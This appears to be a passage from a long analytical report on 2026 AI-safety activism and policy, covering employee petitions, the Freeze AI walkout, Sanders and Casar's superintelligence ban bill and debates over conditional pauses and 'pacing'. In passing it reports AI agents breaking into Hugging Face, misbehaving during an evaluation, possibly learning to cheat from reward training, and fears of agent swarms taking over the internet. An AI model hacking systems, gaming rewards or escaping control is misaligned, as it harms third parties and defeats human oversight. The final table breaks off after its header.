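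Outsiders cannot yet tell whether OpenAI was enforcing ordinary rules on confidentiality, as it says, or whether the three are right, in which case the company has made it harder for its leaders to hear about the next problem. The dispute is worrying either way, because a safety researcher who doesn't know which conversations are allowed may keep quiet to be safe. Employees had complained about secrecy before. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) describes a letter published in June 2024 in which current and former staff of the two companies warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

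The fears had spread by the end of 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others thought training should stop. Two dozen people cannot represent thousands of colleagues, and "many" is vague, but that number of sources is hard to dismiss as a few malcontents.

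Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The July break-in supports this, because OpenAI never meant to release the model chiefly responsible for it.

### What the companies can no longer say they didn't know

The 2023 statement on extinction showed that the chief executives knew of a grave risk, but it did not mention misalignment or say whether anyone could prevent it. An executive who knows the danger is serious might still believe that the company's researchers can handle it. That is hard to keep believing after Hubinger, who leads that research at Anthropic, has said publicly that they have no plan. Anthropic could answer that it still has time to find one before superintelligence arrives, but it would then have to explain what it will do if its models improve faster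 than its research.

The statements are also harder to dismiss as advertising than those of executives. Kayser-Bril suspects that companies talk about existential risk to distract legislators, but Coxon gave up his equity to leave, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. People who already fear AI may also be especially likely to apply for safety jobs.

California uses such warnings in its legal complaint, which quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A general warning like this shows that the company had reason to be careful. The alert of 27 June is better evidence about the break-in, because it went to particular people and concerned particular agents that were misbehaving at the time.

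That alert also shows that it is imprecise to say a company knew something. Some OpenAI employees knew about the message board in May and June, but the leaders who handled the crash in July say they did not. If culpability requires actual awareness, those leaders have a defence. Their defence is much weaker if it is enough that they could have found out, since they would have learned about the board by asking the right colleague. A company can also be to blame for failing to pass on warnings, even if nobody in it had all the facts.

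### Whether staff who stay share the blame

Anyone who helps build a dangerous system contributes to the danger, but a junior engineer has much less control over it than Pachocki or Amodei. Amodei can delay a training run, while most employees can only object, refuse a task or leave. Signing the same petition would make them all look like equals despite this difference.

An employee may also reason that a less careful person would take the job. This is a small-scale version of the competitor argument, which Yudkowsky ridiculed in 2023. It is more convincing for some jobs than for others. A company loses some speed when a researcher who makes training more efficient resigns, at least until it finds a replacement, while the resignation of a misalignment researcher may lose it somebody who would have noticed the next message board. Korbak and his colleagues write that safety staff see risks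 before anyone else.

Hubinger's decision to stay at Anthropic is therefore easier to defend than the company's decision to keep training new models. If Anthropic has no plan, somebody has to look for one, and the company's own models are probably the best place to look. But his presence may also reassure politicians and recruits that the company has the problem under control, which helps it train the next model sooner. Saying publicly that there is no plan makes such reassurance much less likely. A safety researcher who privately agreed with him and said nothing would be harder to excuse.

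Over 1,300 employees signed the petition, including people whom the companies would struggle to replace. Together they have more power than any of them has alone, and they used it to ask the government for help, without threatening to stop work. Employees who believe that training should stop now, as some of Mills's sources do, need a better reason to keep doing it than those who only want governments to be able to slow or stop it if necessary.

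The staff on call on 27 June had more direct control, because they could have stopped the evaluation and decided not to. They deserve some blame if they understood what they were looking at, but OpenAI has admitted that it needed clearer rules about who could stop a run, and writing those rules was managers' job. The company now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an employee who leaves the agents running after such an alert will have far less excuse.

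## The Freeze AI walkout and the bill to ban superintelligence

On Tuesday 20 October 2026, students and activists across the United States walked out, many of them from college classes, to demand a freeze on AI development. The AI company employees who signed the July petition had not threatened to stop work.

Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched that August, organised the walkout. Climate activists founded it with leaders from civil rights organisations and national labour unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, most of which campaign mainly on issues other than AI. These include the trade union National Nurses United, the Women's March, and the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists. Exceptions include Stop the AI Race and Humans in Control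 (2026), which wants a verifiable international agreement "to not build AI we cannot control". Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI is on the list.

Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that the organisers wanted a national freeze and a bigger role for the public in decisions about AI. The slogan "Freeze AI Now" doesn't specify whether companies would have to stop training models, selling them or building data centres. Irreplaceable asks on its home page for "a slowdown", which it explains as preventing the development of AI that poses existential risks. That is closer to a ban on one kind of AI than to a general freeze.

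Activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses, but some of the crowds were small. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, some with signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Dozens of students joined at Purchase College, north of New York City, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If those two crowds were typical, a few thousand people at most took part nationwide. Boston's crowd may have been much larger, since organisers there expected students from seven universities.

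Students at San Diego State University made a narrower demand that day, asking the California State University system to cancel its three-year, $39 million contract with OpenAI (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). The money is trivial to OpenAI, but the university system could grant this demand by itself, whereas a national freeze needs Congress.

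Irreplaceable models itself on the nuclear freeze campaign. Irreplaceable's organisers recall that a million people filled Central Park on 12 June 1982, and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The two governments never adopted the freeze, although they agreed five years later to scrap a whole class of missiles. The nuclear campaign asked both superpowers to stop together, whereas a freeze in the United States alone is much more vulnerable to the argument that competitors would keep going.

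### Quoting the people who build it

Irreplaceable's walkout page has seven quotations from September 2026 under the heading "In their own words…". Five are from current or former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Evan Hubinger. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. The other two are from Senators Chris Murphy and Bernie Sanders. The organisers conclude that the "people building AI say it could kill us all", yet "they are racing ahead anyway".

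This is an effective way to argue, because readers do not have to understand misalignment or trust the campaigners. The evidence had also become stronger. In 2023 FLI could quote Altman only as being "a little bit scared", but on 14 September 2026 he wrote that "we could lose control of the future to AI". OpenAI had released a new model, Astra, eleven days earlier, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

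The organisers' summary fits the researchers better than the executives. Hubinger and Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, say that AI might kill everyone, but neither decides what his company trains. Altman is quoted calling loss of control something "we must avoid". Amodei's sentence mentions no danger. He says that the companies must improve their models more slowly, which is roughly what the marchers wanted. Irreplaceable could have fixed this by quoting the 2023 statement on extinction, which Altman and Amodei both signed.

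The claim that the companies are racing ahead needs evidence of what they do, not just warnings. The release of Astra is some evidence, but OpenAI had held back part of its training after the July break-in, and Anthropic had endorsed the employees' petition. In a statement reprinted by thezvi, Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, pointed to the need for tools to slow development deliberately. The charge may well be fair, because asking for such tools is much easier than slowing down, but the organisers make it without weighing any of this evidence.

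On its home page, Irreplaceable goes further and claims that executives freely admit to building a "doomsday machine" and are indifferent to the danger while they are still making money. None of the seven quotations shows executives admitting that they don't care, and several contradict it. The difference affects how much blame they deserve, because a person who takes a terrible risk because the alternatives look worse is less culpable than one who is indifferent to it. The claim also helps the companies, since Altman can refute it by pointing to his own quotation on the walkout page.

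Using warnings in this way also penalizes candor, since an executive who had kept quiet about the danger would not appear on the page. If campaigners use every frank remark against the company, its lawyers will recommend silence, and the public will lose some of its best information. Campaigners can avoid this by judging companies on what they do after giving a warning, so that they rate a company that warns and slows down above one that says nothing.

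Sanders draws a different conclusion from the same admissions. He argues that if the companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. This claim about what Congress should do needs less proof than an accusation against Altman. A regulator can ground an aircraft because the manufacturer's engineers doubt it is safe, before anyone decides whether the manufacturer was negligent.

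### Extinction, jobs and electricity bills

Irreplaceable claims that AI could kill everyone and that the companies are racing ahead. It also accuses them of "stealing our work, destroying jobs, wrecking our climate, and surveilling our communities". The organisers vow not to give up careers, backyards, privacy or lives "for the sake of AI profit".

These accusations may be true, but the quotations do not support them, and a reader who has just seen Hubinger's estimate may believe them more readily than the evidence on the page justifies. The accusations also need different remedies. The table is based on the assumption that the freeze would stop the training of more powerful models and leave existing ones in use.

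| Complaint | What a freeze would do about it |
|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone | Postpone the danger for as long as the freeze lasted |
| AI destroys jobs | Prevent losses to future models, but let employers go on using present ones |
| Data centres harm the climate | Reduce the need for new ones, though existing models would still use power |
| Companies surveil communities | Very little |
| Companies take people's work | Keep it out of new models, without paying anyone for past use |

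In other ways, combining present harms with the risk of extinction strengthens the case against the companies. Profit gives them a motive, which makes it harder for them to plead that competition trapped them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors made that point in 2023. They also complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and a campaign that takes layoffs and surveillance seriously answers that complaint. Data centres connect the two sets of worries, since a town that refuses one may slightly slow the training of the next model. All the complaints share the charge that the companies collect the gains while people who were never asked bear the harm.

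That last argument is about who should decide, and it would hold even if AI were perfectly safe. The combined message therefore strengthens the case for public control of AI but makes the accusation that the companies are gambling with everyone's lives less clear. It also lets a company answer some of the criticism at little cost, by paying writers and subsidising local electricity bills, while still training its next model on schedule.

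The organisers have a practical reason to accept this. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* begins with existing anger about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and children, which the group hopes to turn into political power. Extinction is not among the grievances it lists for this stage. The group would then build a broader coalition in 2027, press candidates in 2028 and have binding federal rules in force by 1 January 2030. A movement may need that long, but the date fits poorly with the word "now". On Hubinger's estimate, waiting until 2030 would mean running a considerable part of the risk.

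### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Seven months before the walkout, another broad coalition handled the same mixture of complaints more carefully. Faith groups, unions, conservative broadcasters and progressive organisations drafted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) at a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, and FLI announced it on 4 March. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, quotes FLI's Anthony Aguirre blaming "Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans".

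The coalition agreed on 33 principles, which offer specific remedies for most of the complaints. It wants chatbots tested for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts before companies release them. It also wants developers to be liable for inadequate safety controls, and nobody to be able to use AI as a "liability shield", which is the danger Nguyen and colleagues see in talk of rogue agents. The coalition would forbid AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It would also prohibit superintelligence, in almost the same words as FLI's statement of October 2025. The new condition is easier to satisfy, because scientists must agree that the work "can be done" safely rather than that it "will be done" safely.

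By early December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. One signatory is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division. By signing, he endorsed criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. The threat of prison might make executives more careful, but the penalties, like the lawsuits that Tegmark and Ball argued about, could not be enforced after an extinction.

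Signatories may not share every fear behind the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, supported "the spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement. Its eight policy demands concern matters such as collective bargaining, copyright and training, and none mentions superintelligence. The institute also wanted people to "recognize the limitations" of the technology, which suggests that it does not expect extinction. Some of Irreplaceable's partners may also have joined the walkout without sharing every fear behind it.

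### Thirteen students in OpenAI's lobbying office

On Monday 10 August, thirteen students occupied OpenAI's office in Washington for two hours before they were removed, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. They took the same legal risk as Stop AI but chose their target better. Stop AI had chained the doors of a closed headquarters on a Saturday, while the students went on a working day to the office OpenAI uses to lobby Congress. Their protest therefore fits the charge Tegmark made in 2023, that the companies' lobbyists defeat the rules that could end the race. To prove that charge, they would still need to show what OpenAI had lobbied for, because Altman was publicly calling for more government oversight that summer and autumn.

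### What Sanders and Casar would ban

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. He had tried an indirect approach in March with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop new data centre construction until Congress passed safeguards.

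The ban would be permanent unless a later Congress repealed it; neither scientific consensus nor a public vote could end it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. FLI's definition requires a system to outperform people on essentially all tasks. The bill's threshold is therefore much lower and would also cover AGI. A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by undermining the American government.

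To stop developers before they get that far, the sponsors would also ban systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to greatly speed up AI research, deceive people, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. MIRI's treaty team rejected limits of this kind because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a developer could break the law by accident and find out only after training.

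Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written its rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before releasing a model to the public. The pause has no fixed length, so its effect would depend heavily on the president who appointed the department's head. A president who wanted to prolong the pause could delay the rules for years, while one who opposed it could have lax rules written in a few months.

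Anyone who broke or evaded these provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

The sponsors base part of their case against the companies on the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, cites Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous for the available safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling" of its models in similar circumstances. These promises are better evidence than general warnings because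 they commit the company to a specific action. But each applies only under certain conditions, which the sponsors need to show had been met. They cite the break-ins by agents from all three companies, which are relevant but may not have crossed the thresholds the companies set. The claim that none of the three had taken "meaningful steps" to honour its promise is also unfair to OpenAI, which had disclosed a partial halt to training a week earlier.

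Some AI company staff supported the bill under their own names. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that might go extremely wrong, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely end in existential catastrophe. Both went well beyond the July petition, which asked only for the ability to slow down.

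### Would it outlaw AI already in use?

The most damaging criticism concerns the bill's list of precursor characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that when the sponsors unveiled the bill, they said that today's models can already hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list, and the bill would ban developing, funding, deploying or possessing a system with either one. The leading models would therefore be illegal by the sponsors' own description.

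Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs, so he probably does not want to abolish all frontier AI. The department could in theory order a company to remove a forbidden ability from a model and keep the rest. That might work for knowledge about pathogens, but a model that writes excellent software can also write the software used in AI research. The sponsors need either a higher threshold or an exemption for existing models.

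Reason also objects that the bill would punish developers for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done, and that the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The objection to punishing risk is weaker. Governments already forbid people to keep explosives without a licence, and nobody could enforce a law that applied only after human extinction. The campaigns do accuse the companies of recklessness. But because the bill's list of abilities is so vague, penalties for recklessness could expose an engineer to prison for misjudging what a model would learn.

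*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new corporate offence for preventable harm caused by AI agents. The offence would suit the break-in at Hugging Face, because ordinary hacking law probably does not cover a company that was merely careless. The threat of prosecution might also encourage companies to look for intrusions sooner. Anthropic found three by its own models only when it reviewed its tests after OpenAI's disclosure.

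### China and the charge of a manufactured panic

Industry critics told Casar that the United States should not impose a pause without an international agreement. He replied that relying on companies' voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it does not address the worry about China. The bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban and use export controls in the meantime, but the American pause would begin whether or not China agreed. Trump had just told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders urged him to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

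Even groups that fear superintelligence were divided over the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi.

Other opponents think the alarm is artificial. Trump described efforts to regulate AI internationally as a "globalist scheme", and Nirit Weiss-Blatt has long accused campaigners of spreading "AI panic". They can point to FLI's plan, reported by Hardin, to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states under the slogan "Protect What's Human". Irreplaceable's organisers assume instead that "the anger is already here" and only needs organising. Polls support them about unease in general, since most Americans think AI is developing too fast. But a campaign that combines anger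 about electricity bills with fear of extinction makes it hard to tell how many people share the fear. Advertising may have spread that fear, but it cannot explain why Hubinger and Gao, who work for AI companies, express it too.

### Prospects in Congress

The bill was unlikely to pass from the start, because Republicans controlled Congress, Trump opposed government limits on AI, and members had failed to agree on much milder rules. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again.

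By November Casar was talking about a narrower law. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Casar responded by posting "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. He would first need to define the term. According to Reason, it appears only once in the full bill, without a definition, and a workable definition would have to separate AI that designs its successor from the coding assistants that nearly every software company now uses.

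## The demand that chief executives promise to stop if rivals do

Sanders and Casar want Congress to make the companies stop. Other campaigners have asked the chief executives to promise publicly a conditional pause, in which each company would stop if the other leading developers did. The executives could make this promise without waiting for Congress.

### Why the companies say they carry on

Dario Amodei has made the competitor argument at the greatest length. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, he wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he thinks stopping would have a downside even if no rival took advantage of it.

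Amodei also argues that Anthropic improves other companies by competing with them, which he called the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. A company that gave up frontier models would probably lose most of this influence. But Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, although nobody can know how fast its rivals would have moved without it.

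China is the harder part of the argument. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, those projects "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk". He says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

Sam Altman accepts that the competitor argument has limits. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." He may have meant rivalry between American companies or America's rivalry with China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia hardly need the argument, because they see no reason for a joint slowdown. Zuckerberg says the threat of liability already gives each company an incentive to train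 its models safely, and Huang says market forces make new laws unnecessary.

### How the condition answers the argument

A chief executive who is asked to stop only if rivals do cannot refuse on the grounds that competitors would continue. The same applies to the argument about China if the condition includes Chinese developers. An executive who still refuses must have another reason, such as the benefits of AI or a belief that the company can already build it safely, so the demand is useful to campaigners even when executives reject it.

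Marchers in San Francisco in July 2026 demanded that each chief executive publicly commit to pausing "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". The novelist Robin Sloan recorded this wording, the fullest version of the demand, in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026). Sloan would not have joined a march with the vague message "AI BAD", but admired the "elegance" of this demand.

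If Anthropic promises to stop once OpenAI has stopped, and OpenAI promises to stop once Anthropic has, both can keep their promises forever while training ever stronger models, because neither has to go first. The promises would work only if the companies also agreed on a time to stop together. Michael Trazzi of Stop the AI Race, the group behind the march, seems to regard the promises as a first step. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) quotes him as saying that once everyone had agreed to a conditional pause, "I think we can enforce" it.

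### Two hunger strikes in September 2025

Trazzi had first made the demand of a single company. In September 2025 he and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. According to Stop The AI Race (2026), their main request was that Demis Hassabis agree to a conditional pause. Hassabis did not agree during the strike.

Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI was fasting outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters that same month. He demanded that Amodei meet him, acknowledge that AI might threaten human existence and call for an end to the technology's development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter ended the fast after 30 days because, he told Gazetteer SF, his "body was beginning to shut down".

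Amodei could easily have agreed to the first two requests, and he was already warning publicly about catastrophe. The third request would have required him to abandon the reasoning he founded Anthropic on. The demand on Hassabis was much smaller, since he could have agreed to it and still believed that his company should build AI for as long as others did.

### Hassabis's answer and the marches of early 2026

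Hassabis came close to agreeing four months later. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said he would be open to a conditional pause, according to Stop The AI Race. This is consistent with an earlier interview in which he dismissed a pause by only some companies as useless. He would join a pause that included everyone, but doubts that one can be arranged. Stop The AI Race also reported that Amodei said at the same meeting that he would "figure something out" if the decision were up to only him and Hassabis, which it is not.

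Campaigners used Hassabis's answer to press the other chief executives. On 28 February more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against harm from existing AI products, and other groups. The marchers demanded that the chief executives publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation. They also criticised the British government for promising to make AI safety a priority and then passing no law. PauseAI told the press that Hassabis had already backed a pause in principle, and called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same.

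Neither had done so three weeks later, when Stop the AI Race held its first San Francisco march on 21 March. The marchers went from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's xAI. They wanted Amodei, Altman and Musk to commit publicly to pausing if every other laboratory did the same, with independent auditors checking compliance. "Demis has taken the first step," the organisers wrote. Campbell saw dozens of protesters outside Anthropic, while the event page lists 189 attendees. The organisers got no promise, and in July they marched to OpenAI and Anthropic with the same demand.

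On 24 February, Anthropic dropped its binding commitment to halt development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, according to Live in the Future's *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause 101 Days After Removing Its Own*. On 5 June it published a post calling for a collective slowdown and promised research into the systems that would make one credible. Anthropic can consistently think that stopping is worthwhile only if its rivals stop too. But campaigners have good reason to ask what would prevent a company from withdrawing a conditional promise in the same way.

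The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, doubted that Anthropic's research would help much. The group had tried to promote a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It found that people knew what such a body should do, but the hard part was persuading rival states to commit to it, especially if they had to share data or give up an advantage.

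### "Pacing" in place of pausing

Amodei's September essay went further than the June post. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because companies were using it to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could take over the internet.

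He was nevertheless careful to say that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, so that safety research could keep up, and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the access an employee has, including to its training processes. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
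3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

For the second step, he prefers "checkpoints" based on what a model can do, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). For example, a model that can escape ordinary sandboxes would need certified alignment properties before release. For the third, he suggests four possible agreements with Beijing. He considers a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible, a speed limit on AI that improves itself just about possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon.

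Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because models then could not deceive people or act on their own to any significant extent. He compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". That is a good reason to expect less from alignment research in 2023. But FLI also wanted to use the six months to set up audits and safety protocols, and that work could have begun without a dangerous model. In 2026 Amodei himself was asking for outside evaluators and legislation, with much less time to arrange them.

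Other executives answered within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis, whom news reports now called DeepMind's chairman, said "the direction is correct". Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). None of these replies was a promise to stop, and Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid.

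Critics on both sides suspected the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official who worries that a slowdown would help China, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or rules that suit the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. He agreed that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. His objection would apply even if every chief executive made a sincere promise, because the companies would still decide when to stop and restart.

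The government mostly left the problem to the companies. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

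### What a six-week delay is worth

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and better protect the model's weights from theft. No incident had prompted the decision, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

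Anthropic postponed one large training run. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls that figure a slight underestimate, but the reason for the low estimate is plausible. Anthropic's other research continued, so it can use whatever its researchers learn in the meantime.

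Amodei and the forecasters could both be right. A six-week slowdown may lose Anthropic customers and part of its lead, yet barely change when the industry builds something dangerous. His willingness to risk those losses is some evidence that he is sincere, and it answers Sacks's dare to a small extent. The slowdown also shows that a company can slow down alone for a short time, as OpenAI did after the July break-in.

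Amodei announced another measure that the forecasters thought more useful. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. If it continued this while AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, Lifland estimates that the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. For legislation, Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay these milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that restricting how companies use a new model matters more than briefly postponing the next one.

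In the same essay, Amodei rejected a pause more firmly than before, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" refers to whether rivals would cooperate, and a conditional promise would meet that objection. But because he also considers a pause undesirable, he might refuse even if all his rivals agreed. One of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, would no longer apply if China stopped too. His other two reasons, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, would still apply. He wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that people could not build it safely, "we would stop".

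That last promise is in one way stronger than the one campaigners want, because it does not depend on what rivals do. But Amodei did not say what evidence would change his mind, and the company itself would judge that evidence. He evidently does not think the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence, which Hubinger had admitted in September, is reason enough to stop.

### OpenAI's limits and the problem of measuring them

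On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

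This is closer to a conditional pause than anything in Amodei's essays. A developer that reached a limit without adequate safeguards would have to wait there, and so would its rivals. But the limits would bind only the companies that accepted them, and Altman and Brockman did not promise to stop at any particular point.

They also needed a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. The tester shows the model a passage one piece at a time and records the probability the model gave each piece before seeing it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If the model gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely options.

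Perplexity is attractive because it gives a single number, which companies could compare on the same text. Four days later, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for succeeding at tasks.

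The third objection is the most worrying for safety, because a company could keep its model's text prediction just short of the limit and use reinforcement learning to make it much better at hacking or AI research. Training by reward may already have taught the agents in the July break-in to cheat, and a badly chosen limit could encourage more of this training. Kaplan's criticism does not rule out agreed limits, but the companies would need several measures, including tests of what a model can do.

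### The hunger strike of November 2026

Elliot Callender, 22, fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters and posted daily updates from 23 November. His central demand was that Anthropic "stop doing RSI", or recursive self-improvement, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). He also wanted the company to stop training and developing AI, and to spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Several people joined him in skipping Thanksgiving dinner.

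Callender's terms are easier to meet than they sound, because he listed eight conditions and said he would end the strike if Anthropic met any one of them, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). One was a warning to users that AI might kill everyone. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) ("Activist fasts for a third day outside Anthropic, demanding a warning about AI risks") puts the number of users at about 250 million. The warning would require little of Anthropic, and Amodei already writes about catastrophic risks in his essays. The argument about competitors is also much weaker against a warning than against a halt to training, since a company could add a warning to its product and continue all its research.

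Callender said that several Anthropic employees had spoken to him sympathetically. He also said it would be "bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days", and planned to take his demand to OpenAI next, according to *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026). Amodei announced the training delay on the eighth day of the strike, but nothing suggests that Callender caused it. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that Callender was still fasting on 2 December, so he evidently did not think the announcement met any of his conditions.

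### What a promise would need

Of the executives, only Hassabis has accepted the campaigners' demand even in principle. The table compares his answer with the later ones.

| Answer | Who else would have to act | What would lead to a stop | Does it meet the demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
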